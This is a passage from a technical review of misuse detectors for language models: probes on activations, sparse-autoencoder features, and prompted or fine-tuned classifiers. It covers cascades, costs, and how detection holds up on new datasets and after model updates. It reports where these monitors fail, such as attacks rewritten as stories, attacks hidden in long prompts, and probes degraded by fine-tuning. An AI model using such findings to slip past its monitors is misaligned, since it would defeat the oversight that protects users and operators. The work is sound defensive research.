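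Kantamneni and colleagues used SAE features to find comparable flaws, then found that plain probes would have exposed them too. In a dataset of text by people and by ChatGPT, the most revealing feature responded mainly to full stops, because the ChatGPT texts ended with one more often than the human texts did. When the researchers ran an ordinary raw-activation probe over 2.8 million tokens of unrelated text, it scored highest on punctuation. This method is a stronger baseline than inspecting single activations because it uses the whole direction the probe has learned. A word-count classifier that treats punctuation marks as words might have revealed either problem with even less computation, though it could hardly have revealed a cue as abstract as an academic style.

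The other example is more favorable to SAE features. A feature that responded to ungrammatical sentences often conflicted with the labels in a well-known grammar dataset, and a majority vote of three language models suggested that 25% of the labels were wrong. A raw-activation probe also revealed many of the same errors. But on the mislabelled sentences, the single feature matched the corrected labels considerably more often than the raw-activation probe, which had learned from the faulty labels. SAEs also split the basis for a classifier's decisions into many parts that people can check separately, whereas a plain probe gives only one direction.

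Marks thinks SAE features are mainly useful for removing a misleading cue rather than discovering it. He and others had used them to stop an occupation classifier from relying on gender, without any examples labelled for gender. Simply deleting gendered words later turned out to work well on the same task. Another participant in the discussion doubted that developers would often need SAE features for this, because they could usually collect data that separates the cue from the target. Kale and Vishwanath did so for prompt injection with their look-alikes.

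Marks considers it a fair test to let people discard features that they judge irrelevant. Kantamneni and colleagues tried a version of this with a language model as the judge. On two tasks with changed prompts, keeping only the feature the model ranked most relevant raised the AUROC by 0.024 and 0.052, much less than the change in prompts had lowered it. Some features, such as the one for "living room", were relevant but did not respond to the new wording.

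The explanations can also be wrong. One feature identified places in Italy with an AUROC of 0.989, but its automatic description was about the names of researchers and scientific authors. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) tested whether features that correlate with a concept also have the causal connection their labels suggest. In one realistic configuration, 77% of the matched features were candidates for what it calls "acting on noise". It recommends using SAE signals only to flag cases for closer review, and repeating the validation after each retraining.

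Developers can get much of an SAE's benefit for cleaning data without running one in the live system. Smith and colleagues note that the flaws are in the data, so a developer could find them with an SAE on a small open model and then train a raw-activation probe on a larger one. That would avoid the SAE's extra memory use and loss of information. The live detector needs SAE features only if someone will use them to understand individual alarms.

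Some loss of accuracy might be acceptable for that purpose. *A Few Bad Neurons* (2026) found that an SAE probe for sycophancy was less accurate than a raw-activation probe, but a handful of features carried nearly all of its weight. Tillman and Mossing detected harassment competitively with ten features when they had plenty of training data. An investigator could read descriptions of the ten features beside a flagged conversation, but none of these studies measured whether this leads to faster or more accurate decisions.

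## Do activation probes beat language-model classifiers, alone or in combination?

Raw-activation probes lack the advantage over language-model classifiers that they have over word counts. Results depend mostly on how good the classifier is. Probes have beaten ready-made safety filters and small fine-tuned models. The best large models have usually detected more than the probes, but used thousands or even millions of times as much compute. Combining a probe with a text classifier often works better than using either alone, although the probe may add nothing if the classifier is strong enough.

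### Ready-made safety classifiers

The safety classifiers that several companies have released publicly are the easiest language-model classifiers for a probe to beat. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026) fitted linear probes to 12 small models of 0.5 to 1.3 billion parameters, using only 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts for each. The probes had an average AUROC of 0.982 and a TPR of 79.7% at an FPR of 1%. A public nine-billion-parameter safety classifier had an AUROC of 0.94 but a TPR of only 30%.

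Part of that gap may come from differences in training data rather than from the use of activations. The probes were trained on prompts from AdvBench and Alpaca, which also supplied part of the test set, while the safety classifier had learned its makers' definition of harm from other data. The two collections also differ superficially. AdvBench's harmful prompts all end with a full stop and Alpaca's instructions usually don't, so Llorente-Saguer removed final punctuation before training. The vocabulary still differed, and Wang and colleagues found that word counts alone can nearly separate harmful test prompts from ordinary instructions. However, the test set also included harmful prompts from two collections the probes had not seen, and harmless prompts that sound dangerous.

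Beating a ready-made guardrail may not be much of an achievement. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* describes tests from early 2025 in which researchers at CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, compared specialised guardrails with general-purpose models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3.5. With a one-line instruction to classify each prompt as harmful or benign, the general-purpose models did better overall. Two guardrails detected none of the plainly worded harmful questions in some of the most dangerous categories, including hacking. Some guardrails flagged anything written in a known jailbreak format, even a request for a hot chocolate recipe.

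The researchers ranked the systems by a score that, like the net reclassification improvement, gives equal weight to a percentage point of detection and a percentage point of false positives. This is far too lenient about false alarms when misuse is rare. Although they tested no probes, anyone who reports that a probe beats a commercial guardrail should also compare the probe with a frontier model given a one-line prompt.

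The same tests give a reason to run a separate detector, since models often answered questions that they classified as harmful when asked. Mistral Large's classifications and behaviour disagreed on more than half of the prompts. A model may therefore have the information needed to recognise misuse but not act on it, and both prompts and probes can be used to extract that information.

### Small classifiers trained on the same prompts

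Cunningham, Peng and colleagues at Anthropic ran a fairer test by training the probes and the text classifiers on the same 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of which were requests for information about bioweapons. The text classifiers were four smaller, fine-tuned Claude models that needed 0.6%, 2%, 9% and 25% as much computation as the protected model. The test set had about 6,500 harmful prompts, including 2,500 that had drawn harmful answers from a model in an earlier exercise where people tried to break its safeguards.

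The researchers ranked the detectors by log-space AUROC, which concentrates on low FPRs:

| Detector using the protected model's internals | Computation, as a share of the protected model's | Closest fine-tuned classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Mean-pooled probe | 0.1% | worse than the one costing 0.6% |
| Moving-average probe | 0.1% | between those costing 2% and 9% |
| Probe on an appended question | 3% | between those costing 2% and 9% |
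| One retrained layer | 4.25% | about equal to the one costing 25% |

Most of the costs in this table are illustrative, because Anthropic keeps the model's architecture confidential.

The moving-average probe scores every token and keeps a running average, in which the newest score s_t has half the weight:

average_t = ½ × s_t + ½ × average_(t−1)

This probe's final score is the highest value that the average reaches. The researchers trained it exactly as they trained the mean-pooled probe, so the whole difference between the two comes from how they combine tokens. If they had tried only mean pooling, they would have concluded that probes lose to even the smallest text classifier.

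Like a linear probe, the detector with one retrained layer reuses the protected model's computation. The model runs as usual up to its last layer, and the detector then applies a separate copy of that layer, fine-tuned to classify the prompt as harmful or not. Retraining 2, 4, 8 or 16 layers gave no clear further improvement. On prompts like those in training, detectors of this type had a much higher loss than fully fine-tuned models that did equally well on the test set, so a comparison on such prompts alone would have understated the detectors' value.

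Cunningham, Peng and colleagues note that a developer who wanted a low-compute classifier would train the underlying small model on far more text than they did, which could change the ranking in favour of small text classifiers.

They also put each detector in front of the most expensive one, a fully fine-tuned model as large as the protected model. In such a cascade, the cheap detector dismisses requests that score below a threshold and passes on the rest. The average cost per request is

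cost = c₁ + f × c₂

where c₁ and c₂ are the costs of the cheap and the expensive detector, and f is the share of harmless requests passed on. Misuse is too rare to affect the total. With a probe costing 0.1% of the protected model's computation, an expensive detector costing 100%, and 5% of requests passed on, the total is 5.1%, or about a twentieth of the cost of running the expensive detector on everything. In the experiments, cascades that began with the moving-average probe or the retrained layer cut the cost more than tenfold without a significant loss of performance. The probe was the best first stage when the total had to stay below 5%.

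Some cascades did slightly better than their second, more compute-intensive detector alone, although they discarded the first detector's score once it had passed a request on. An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the second detector alone catches 70 cases of misuse and raises 1,000 false alarms. If a probe placed before it would have dismissed 300 of those false alarms and only one of the catches, the cascade has 69 catches and 700 false alarms. The operator can then lower the second detector's threshold until there are 1,000 false alarms again, which may raise the number of catches above 70. This works only if the two detectors tend to raise false alarms on different harmless requests.

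### Asking a large model instead of probing it

McKenzie and colleagues compared probes trained on the activations of Llama-3.3-70B with the same model prompted to judge the text. Both methods had to detect high-stakes conversations, a broader category than misuse. The researchers trained the probes on about 8,000 synthetic examples and used six test sets from other sources, such as medical notes and social media posts.

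The attention probe had an average AUROC of 0.916, comparable to that of prompted or fine-tuned models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. At an FPR of 1%, it detected 43% of the high-stakes cases, compared with 55% for the best language model. The prompted Llama-3.3-70B had a higher AUROC than the probe, but how much higher is uncertain, because the paper gives its average as 0.929 in one place and 0.970 in another. Performance also varied widely between test sets. The probe beat every rival except Llama-3.3-70B on prompts designed to elicit harmful behaviour, but did worse than nearly all of them on posts about mental health.

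The probe also far outperformed the lexical baselines on the test sets, so vocabulary doesn't explain these results. Word counts alone did classify 88.9% of the training data correctly.

A classifier with 8 billion parameters needs about a million times as much computation as the attention probe, and prompting Llama-3.3-70B needs nearly nine times as much as that classifier. Prompting might take less computation than estimated if the question came at the end of the conversation and the prompted model could reuse the protected model's work, but the researchers didn't test how well this would perform.

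Two features of the experiment complicate the comparison. First, GPT-4o labelled both the training and the test data, so the probes and the fine-tuned classifiers could learn how it applied the label "high-stakes", while the prompted models had to use their own interpretation. Second, the prompted models' scores depended on the instructions. Telling the models to reason before answering raised Gemma-3-12B's AUROC from 0.908 to 0.959 but lowered Llama-3.3-70B's from 0.970 to 0.928. These changes are as large as many of the gaps between the probe and the classifiers it was compared with.

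When McKenzie and colleagues trained the probe on some labelled examples from the same sources as the test data, it overtook the prompted Llama-3.3-70B. As few as 32 examples helped. However, they didn't train the text classifiers on those examples, so the experiment shows that relevant labels help, not that activations have an advantage.

To combine the detectors, they sent the requests about which the probe was least certain to a language model and averaged the two scores. Combined with the probe, a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B that saw only 40% of the requests did as well as it had alone on all of them. Adding a fine-tuned model with a billion parameters also improved on the probe's results, even though that model alone was worse than the probe. But adding a prompted model of the same size made the results much worse than the probe's alone. A plain average gives a poor detector as much weight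 as a good one, whereas a joint model fitted to held-out scores could have learned to give the poor detector almost none.

No combination beat the prompted Llama-3.3-70B at its best, so the probe did not measurably improve that model's accuracy, though it could save most of the cost of running it. As with biomarkers, a signal that improves a weak baseline can add nothing to a strong one. A fitted joint model might have found a small gain that averaging missed.

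The rule for choosing uncertain requests would also need to change for misuse detection. McKenzie and colleagues sent the language model the requests whose probe scores were closest to the median. In test sets that are half high-stakes and half low-stakes, the median falls roughly where the two groups meet. If one request in 10,000 is misuse, the median request is plainly harmless, and the rule would send the language model requests like it. The researchers advise against using the rule in a deployed system.

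### Cyberattack requests to Gemini

The closest contest between probes and large prompted models comes from Google DeepMind, where Kramár and colleagues tried to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes used activations from Gemini 2.5 Flash. The rivals were Gemini 2.5 Flash itself, the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro and the smaller Flash Lite, each with written instructions. The researchers combined the results from nine test sets into one weighted error:

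weighted error = (5 × M + 2 × H + 50 × T) / 57

M is the share of attacks missed, averaged over five test sets. H is the share of harmless cybersecurity questions flagged, and T is the share of unrelated harmless requests flagged, each averaged over two test sets. T has by far the largest weight because most real traffic is harmless and unrelated to cybersecurity. If one request in 10,000 is misuse, then per million requests, a percentage point of T is about 10,000 false alarms and a percentage point of M is one missed attack. At that rate, the weights make catching one attack worth about 1,000 false alarms on unrelated requests, which corresponds to a p of about 0.1% in the net benefit calculation.

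| Detector | Weighted error | M | H | T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.04% | 11.5% | 16.9% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.21% | 19.0% | 9.9% | 0.2% |
| Rolling attention probe, maximum pooling | 2.50% | 11.7% | 12.1% | 1.2% |
| Rolling attention probe, selected version | 2.64% | 16.5% | 9.1% | 1.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 3.71% | 29.3% | 20.1% | 0.5% |
| Mean-pooled linear probe | 6.18% | 58.8% | 9.8% | 0.8% |

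The paper states that the probe with maximum pooling outperforms all the language models, but its reported error of 2.50% is lower only than Flash Lite's and is higher than those of Flash and Pro. The best probes came close to the larger models' error at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost.

The ranking changes with the weights. The researchers first gave missed attacks a weight of 1, then raised it to 5 because the detectors were missing too many attacks. With the original weight, and thresholds chosen to suit it, the selected probe had an error of 0.88%, compared with 0.94% for Pro and 1.32% for Flash. The version with maximum pooling had an error of 0.95%, so it still did not beat Pro. The selected probe did better under these weights because its threshold could be made stricter, while the Gemini models gave only yes-or-no answers. It flagged only 0.3% of unrelated harmless requests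 but missed 29% of attacks. In terms of net benefit, the original weights correspond to a p of about 0.5%, so an operator who tolerates fewer false alarms per catch has more reason to choose the probe.

None of these detectors could be used alone in the running example, a service with 100 cases of misuse per million requests. Over a million requests, Flash would raise about 5,000 false alarms and the selected probe about 10,000.

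Very long prompts account for much of the difference between the probes. Mean pooling failed on them, and a standard attention probe missed 88% of the attacks hidden in them. The selected probe computes an attention-weighted average over every run of ten tokens and uses the highest one. It missed 3% of the long attacks, although it was trained only on short prompts. Training a standard attention probe on long prompts as well gave a slightly lower overall error, 2.38%, but made training 22 times as expensive. Flash Lite also had trouble with long prompts, missing 55% of the same attacks.

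The probes had the advantage of training on about 3,000 labelled prompts, while the Gemini models were given only instructions. The researchers also trained each type of probe 100 times and kept the run that did best on validation data. The study doesn't include a small text classifier fine-tuned on the same prompts, which would have shown how much of the probes' performance came from the labels.

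Kramár and colleagues then built a cascade with two thresholds, which uses the probe's classification when the probe's score is very low or very high and Flash's classification otherwise. This cascade had a lower error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. The paper gives the share of requests sent to Flash as 8% in one place and about 3% in another. The error rose again when more requests were sent to Flash than in the best cascade, which suggests that the probe was right about some requests that Flash got wrong.

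There is good reason to expect the selected probe and Flash, a language-model classifier, to work better together than either does alone, because they made different mistakes. The probe missed 2.4% of attacks that used publicly known jailbreaks, while Flash missed 8.7%. When a model had rewritten attacks as stories, the probe missed 42% and Flash missed 21%.

The evidence that the cascade is more accurate than Flash is weak, much weaker than the evidence that it costs less. Most points on the cost-error curve have overlapping confidence intervals, and the researchers identified the best point from the test results.

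### Adding a probe's score to a text classifier's

*Constitutional Classifiers++* reports the published experiment most like a test of a new biomarker. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues combined a probe's score with that of a good text classifier, then compared the combination with each detector alone at the same false-positive rate. They were trying to detect help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The text classifiers were a fine-tuned Claude Haiku 4.5 and a model about a third of its size. The probe used activations from every layer of Claude Sonnet 4, the model being protected.

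All these detectors follow the conversation while the model writes its answer, so that they can stop it partway. This creates a difficulty in training, because each label describes a whole exchange. Two exchanges may have the same harmless opening, after which only one becomes harmful. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a score of 50% throughout the shared opening. The researchers instead averaged the probe's output over 16 tokens at a time, giving a value z_t at each position, and weighted the error at that position by

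w_t = exp(z_t) / Σ_s exp(z_s)

where the sum runs over all positions in the exchange. Positions that look harmless then count for very little, while a confident false alarm counts heavily. A probe trained without the averaging and the weights let more attacks through, as did probes that used fewer layers.

The probe alone did better than the smaller text classifier and almost as well as Haiku. The test used about 7,000 exchanges from people whom Anthropic had invited to attack its safeguards and whose exchanges it had never used to train a classifier. The researchers set every detector's threshold to flag 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. With the probe alone, about 1.4% of the attacks succeeded, meaning that they drew a harmful answer without being flagged.

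The combined score is a weighted average of the detectors' outputs before the sigmoid:

z = α × z_probe + (1 − α) × z_text

With Haiku as the text classifier, this combination stopped substantially more attacks than either detector alone. It also beat a combination of the two text classifiers, which costs more to run. This comparison matters because averaging any two imperfect detectors tends to cancel some of their errors, even when both use text.

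To explain the result, the researchers ranked the attacks by each detector's score and compared the rankings using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The probe's ranking correlated less with Haiku's than the smaller text classifier's did. They concluded that the probe picks up signals that the text classifiers miss. The low correlation alone would be poor evidence for this, since random scores would correlate even less. The reduction in successful attacks at a fixed FPR is much better evidence.

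It is still unclear why adding the probe to Haiku helped more than adding the smaller text classifier. The probe's errors may have been more independent of Haiku's, or the probe may have helped more only because it was more accurate than the smaller classifier. Separating these explanations would require a second text classifier as accurate as the probe.

The size of the protected model may matter too. Claude Sonnet 4 is larger than Haiku 4.5, so the probe may help because it draws on a larger model's understanding of the conversation. If so, adding the probe might not improve a text classifier built on Sonnet 4, just as McKenzie and colleagues found no gain over a prompted Llama-3.3-70B. The researchers had a Sonnet 4 classifier and used its scores as training labels for the probe, though labels from the original synthetic data worked about as well. They don't report whether the probe improves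 on that classifier. For an operator who can't afford to run a second model that large, the gain over Haiku is what matters.

### Where the fortyfold saving comes from

The final system in *Constitutional Classifiers++* is a cascade. The probe scores every exchange and passes about 5.5% of them to a classifier built on Haiku 4.5. The system then combines the two scores, with a weight of 0.55 on the probe and 0.45 on the classifier. In December 2025, Anthropic ran it on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in shadow mode, which means that it recorded verdicts without acting on them. The paper compares it with three earlier systems:

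| System | Relative computation | Live traffic flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Separate text classifiers for prompts and answers | 100 | 0.073% |
| One text classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small text classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and text classifier combined | 3.5 | 0.050% |

Much of the often-quoted fortyfold saving (from 150 to 3.5) didn't require a probe. Newer models, engineering improvements and a cascade of two text classifiers had already reduced the figure to 27.8. Replacing the small text classifier with a probe produced the remaining eightfold saving.

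That last step follows from how compute adds up in a cascade, where the first stage runs on all traffic and the second only on what the first passes on. Take the compute used by the larger text classifier as 1. The smaller one used about a third as much and passed on about 10% of traffic, so the text-only cascade used 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43. The probe uses almost no compute and passes on 5.5%, so its cascade uses about 0.055, which is lower by a factor of 7.9. The first stage accounted for three quarters of the text-only cascade's compute, so any first stage that used almost none would have saved a great deal.

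The first stage of a cascade can also be a text classifier. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues note that OpenAI's systems begin with a small, fast one that checks only whether a conversation is about a sensitive topic such as biology. For an operator with access to activations, a text-only cascade like this is the natural baseline for claims about cost.

The new system's flag rate of 0.05% is far below the 0.38% reported for Anthropic's first published system of this kind, but above the rates for the two systems in the middle of the table. In a million requests, the new system would flag 500 and the text-only cascade 360. The additional 140 could be misuse that the text-only cascade missed or false alarms. The paper doesn't report how many flagged exchanges were harmful, so neither the false-positive rate nor the precision is known. Some additional false alarms are likely, because the probe on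 its own flagged more harmless scientific requests than the text classifiers did.

Attack tests don't show which system is safer either. People made about 198,000 attempts against the final system and found one serious weakness, compared with five in 569,000 attempts against the text-only cascade. At the cascade's rate, 198,000 attempts would turn up about 1.7 weaknesses, so finding only one could easily be luck.

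### What a measured increment still lacks

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues fixed the false-positive rate, used a strong baseline and tested a combined score, which is most of what a medical statistician would ask for. But they chose α, the weight in the combined score, to minimise successful attacks on the test set, whereas fitting a joint model would have meant estimating α from separate data. Their choice probably introduced little bias, because α is a single number and equal weights worked almost as well.

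The size of the gain is harder to judge because the paper shows it in a chart and calls it substantial, but doesn't state how many more attacks the combination stopped. Calculating the net benefit requires that number, with a confidence interval that accounts for how many of the 7,000 exchanges came from the same people using the same trick.

All the thresholds were also set on WildChat, where few conversations resemble requests for help with weapons. Chemists and biologists are the users most likely to be wrongly flagged, and the paper doesn't report how often the combined detector flags their requests. If adding the probe catches more attacks but also wrongly flags more scientists, a false-positive rate measured on general conversation would miss most of those extra false alarms.

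The experiment on 7,000 attacks shows that a probe can improve a good text classifier, and the live trial shows that the combined system takes little compute to run. But neither shows how much additional misuse the probe catches in practice. The live results come from different systems at different times, and Anthropic didn't report verdicts from the text-only cascade and the final system on the same traffic.

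## Does an advantage survive new data, attackers and model updates?

Medical researchers expect a test to do worse on patients unlike those it was developed on, so they try it on new patients before relying on it. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* (Collins, Dhiman and colleagues, 2024) calls this external validation. A random split of one dataset is not a substitute, because both halves share whatever is peculiar to that dataset, even though they contain different patients.

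Medical prediction models vary widely in how much performance they lose on new patients. *Artificial intelligence models for predicting acute kidney injury* reports that AUROCs often fell by nearly 0.05 to 0.1. Among the stomach cancer models in *Prognostic Models for Predicting Overall Survival in Patients with Primary Gastric Cancer*, the median fall was 0.029 and the largest was 0.290.

### Very sick patients and very healthy controls

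One cause of such losses is the spectrum effect, in which a test looks better when the people in a study are either very sick or very healthy. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, give the example of a pregnancy test. At an antenatal clinic, nearly everyone is either clearly pregnant or a friend or relative who isn't, so the test makes few mistakes. In the wider community, some women are in the first weeks of pregnancy, so the test will miss more pregnancies.

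They also describe a hypothetical test for bacterial infection. The test has a TPR of 97% and an FPR of 3% in a study whose infected patients come from an ear, nose and throat clinic and whose controls come from an orthopaedic clinic. In the general population, its TPR is 72% and its FPR is 8%. If 10% of a doctor's patients with the relevant symptoms have a bacterial infection, the study's figures imply a precision of 78%, while the general-population figures imply 50%.

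Usher-Smith and colleagues explain that a test's TPR and FPR are fixed only in special cases, although introductions to medical statistics often treat them as fixed in general. Recalculating a misuse detector's precision for realistic traffic therefore corrects only part of the error that an easy test set introduces. The size of the effect is uncertain even in medicine. *Evidence of bias and variation in diagnostic accuracy studies* (2006) found that studies with severe cases and healthy controls reported odds ratios 4.9 times as high as other studies, but the confidence interval ran from 0.6 to 37.3.

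Many test sets for misuse detectors pair blatant attacks with ordinary chat. Live traffic also includes veiled requests for harmful help, and questions from chemists and security engineers that resemble misuse. A test set without these overstates the true positive rate and misses false alarms on specialists' questions. A test set full of harmless prompts that sound dangerous would instead exaggerate the false positive rate on general traffic. Tsatsos's probes flagged far more of these prompts than of ordinary instructions.

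### Leaving out a whole dataset

Researchers with data from several sources can improve on a random split by building the model on all the sources but one, testing it on the one they left out, and repeating this until each source has been left out once. Collins and colleagues call this internal-external cross-validation. A model that predicts which COVID-19 patients will deteriorate did well on this test, with an AUROC between 0.75 and 0.77 in each of nine regions of the UK.

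In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) applied the same method to detectors of malicious prompts, calling it leave-one-dataset-out testing. The 18 public datasets contained about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. Some of the malicious prompts were harmful requests and jailbreaks, which are misuse by the user. Others were prompt injections or attempts to extract a secret password from the model. Fomin merged two datasets that shared a system prompt, which left 17 rounds of testing. The main detector was a linear probe on the model's raw activations at the last token of the user's message.

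Six of the 17 datasets contained only malicious prompts and five contained only harmless ones. For those eleven, a probe that recognises the source of a prompt also knows its label. An ordinary split rewards this because the training data include examples from every source. Leaving out a whole dataset prevents it. The probe's AUROC fell sharply on all four models:

| Protected model | AUROC, ordinary cross-validation | AUROC, one dataset left out |
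|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

For Llama, the share of malicious–harmless pairs in which the detector rated the harmless prompt as more likely to be malicious rose from 0.4% to 8.8%. A conventional held-out test set did not reveal this problem (AUROC 0.997) because its prompts came from the same sources as the training data.

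Part of the fall may come from pooling the scores. Fomin used a different probe for each dataset but calculated one AUROC from all the scores together. If one probe gives higher scores overall than another, the pooled ranking gets worse even if each probe ranks its own dataset well. Among the six datasets with both kinds of prompt, the AUROC within a dataset ranged from 0.655 to 0.994, so ranking clearly failed on some of them too.

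Results also varied widely between datasets. At the default threshold, the probe on Llama caught 91% of the harmful requests in AdvBench but only 43% of those in HarmBench. It flagged 0.4% of the harmless instructions in Dolly and 17% of a collection of company emails. On one set of prompt injections, the probe on Llama caught 99% and the probe on the smallest Qwen model caught none. When Fomin left AdvBench and HarmBench out of the training data at once, leaving no dataset of plain harmful requests, the share caught in those two datasets fell from 71% to 45%. An operator facing a new kind of misuse would similarly have no dataset of it to train on.

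The best threshold also varied, from 0.01 on some datasets to 0.73 on another. A threshold that gives an acceptable FPR on one dataset may therefore give a very different FPR on another.

### What the SAE features show

Fomin used SAE features to look for cues that depend on particular datasets. A classifier trained on these features could tell which of the 18 datasets a prompt came from 96.6% of the time. One trained on raw activations managed 89.1%, and guessing would give about 5.6%. To find out which features a misuse detector uses in this way, Fomin calculated how much of its weight each feature keeps when a dataset is missing from the training data:

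retention of feature j = the minimum over all datasets i of w_j(without i) / w_j

Here w_j is the feature's weight in a detector trained on all the datasets, and w_j(without i) is its weight after training without dataset i. A retention near 1 means no single dataset accounts for the weight. Fomin counted a feature as a shortcut if its retention was below 0.5.

By this definition, 14 of the 50 most heavily weighted features were shortcuts on Llama-3.1-8B, and 22 of 50 on Gemma-3-27B. These counts depend on the cut-off. On Llama, a cut-off of 0.3 would give 7 shortcuts instead of 14, and a cut-off of 0.7 would give 28. Taking the minimum over 18 datasets also makes a low value more likely, because a large change on one dataset is enough to produce it.

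Six of Llama's 14 shortcuts were more active on malicious prompts than on harmless ones, so they looked like genuine signs of an attack. One of them kept only 3% of its weight when a single dataset was left out. Someone who checked only which prompts activated the features would probably have approved all six, which weakens the argument that SAE features make a detector's mistakes easy to find.

But the shortcuts do not explain the fall in AUROC. Removing all 14 changed the average AUROC on the mixed datasets only from 0.867 to 0.866, apparently because other features carried the same information. Fomin tried seven remedies, and the best raised accuracy by 0.7 percentage points. Another removed the 16 directions in the raw activations that best identified the dataset. This raised accuracy by 21 points on one dataset but lowered it by 34 on another, and overall accuracy fell by 1.75 points.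 Removing random directions had almost no effect. The directions that identify a dataset evidently overlap with those that identify an attack, so it is hard to remove one set without damaging the other.

SAE probes did not consistently outperform raw-activation probes on unseen datasets. On Llama-3.1-8B, the SAE probe had an AUROC of 0.838, compared with 0.912 for the raw-activation probe. On Gemma-3-27B, the SAE probe was more accurate (76.2% vs. 68.3%). On Llama-3.3-70B, the raw-activation probe did slightly better.

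### Do text classifiers lose as much?

A fall in the probe's performance doesn't by itself reduce its incremental value, because new data may also make the text classifier worse. If gain means the performance of the joint model minus that of the text classifier, then

gain on new data = gain on old data + text classifier's loss − joint model's loss

The gain shrinks only if the joint model loses more than the text classifier does. Fomin did not retrain any text classifier with the same datasets left out, so the study cannot show which loses more. It does compare the probe on Llama-3.1-8B with three ready-made alternatives. Prompt-Guard-2 is a small text classifier for jailbreaks and prompt injections, Llama-Guard-3 is a larger one for harmful content, and the judge is Llama-3.1-8B itself, prompted to classify the text. The table gives the share of attacks caught when the probe's threshold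 matches each rival's FPR on harmless datasets:

| Detector | FPR | Harmful requests | Jailbreaks | Indirect injections | Password extraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt-Guard-2 | 0.4% | 36.7% | 48.5% | 37.3% | 100% |
| Probe | 0.4% | 45.8% | 20.4% | 20.5% | 11.5% |
| Llama-Guard-3 | 3.0% | 97.4% | 28.9% | 27.4% | 15.2% |
| Probe | 3.0% | 63.9% | 55.6% | 60.4% | 54.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B as judge | 4.4% | 85.8% | 60.0% | 7.1% | 31.8% |
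| Probe | 4.4% | 67.0% | 62.7% | 64.9% | 63.4% |

At the lowest false positive rate, Prompt-Guard-2 caught nearly twice as many indirect injections as the probe, although Fomin writes in the summary that the probe did better on them. Prompt-Guard-2 led in three of the four categories and trailed only on harmful requests, which it was not built to detect. Its perfect score on password extraction may be misleading, since every prompt in that category has the same system prompt and a classifier that reacted to it would flag them all.

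The first column matters most for misuse in the ordinary sense, and there the probe did clearly worse than both Llama-Guard-3 and the judge. The probe beat both by more than 30 percentage points on password extraction and on indirect injections, where the attacker is usually a third party rather than the user. It also caught 94.5% of injections in tool results, while the judge caught 21.5%. The two ready-made classifiers could not process the tool descriptions.

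The judge's results depended heavily on its instructions. With four prompts, it caught between 11% and 93% of indirect injections, at FPRs from 0.5% to 18.9%. The judge caught 46% at an FPR of 3.5% with the best usable prompt, while the probe caught 68% at about the same FPR.

Llama-Guard-3 and the probe had opposite strengths on harmful requests and jailbreaks, so combining them is worth trying. Fomin suggests using probes alongside text classifiers but did not fit a joint model. Training data also complicate the comparison, because the probe was tested on a dataset it had never seen, while the ready-made classifiers had been trained on other data chosen by their developers. Text-based methods can also fail badly on unfamiliar prompts. Of two other text classifiers, both built to detect prompt injections, one missed every harmful request and the other flagged 82% of harmless prompts.

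Tsatsos's results allow a more direct comparison, since the probes and the text classifier learned from the same XSTest prompts and then faced the same new ones from OR-Bench. The text classifier's AUROC fell by 0.088. Every probe's fell by more, so each probe's lead shrank:

| Probe | Lead over text on XSTest | Lead over text on OR-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.150 | 0.107 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.180 | 0.029 |
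| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.171 | 0.062 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.203 | 0.200 |

The text classifier here used only character strings, and its score had less room to fall because it started closer to 0.5. By contrast, on new prompts, word counts seem to have lost more than the probe in McKenzie and colleagues' experiments, and fully fine-tuned text classifiers lost more than retrained layers in those of Cunningham, Peng and colleagues. These results don't support a general rule about which kind of detector loses more.

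A particular operator could settle this question with a side-by-side test of the kind hospitals have run on alarms for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared two versions of one such alarm on about 227,000 hospital visits. The new version's AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 across four US health systems. The score needed to catch 60% of cases ranged from 14 to 37 on a scale of 0 to 100, so no hospital could safely have used another's threshold. The new version still beat the old one at all four, which shows that an improvement can be consistent even when performance and thresholds vary. However, each health system had first fine-tuned the new version on its own past patients, so local data may account for part of its lead.

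### When the protected model changes

Updating a model can change the activations that a probe was trained on, a problem that text classifiers don't have because they don't use activations. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained linear probes on two open models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, then updated the models and tested the same probes again. The probes were trained to detect harmful prompts, high-stakes situations, personal data, and prompts that the model should refuse.

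Some updates used quantization, which stores a model's weights less precisely to save memory. Others used LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of additional weights. An operator can keep these separate or merge them into the model. QLoRA applies the same technique to a quantized model. Duan repeated each test at six layers and with five different samples of the training data, for 2,520 results in total:

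| Update | Median change in AUROC | Results with a fall of 0.05 or more | Results with an AUROC below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization (three kinds) | −0.002 to −0.006 | 0.8% to 3.3% | 0% |
| LoRA, kept separate | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| LoRA, merged | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

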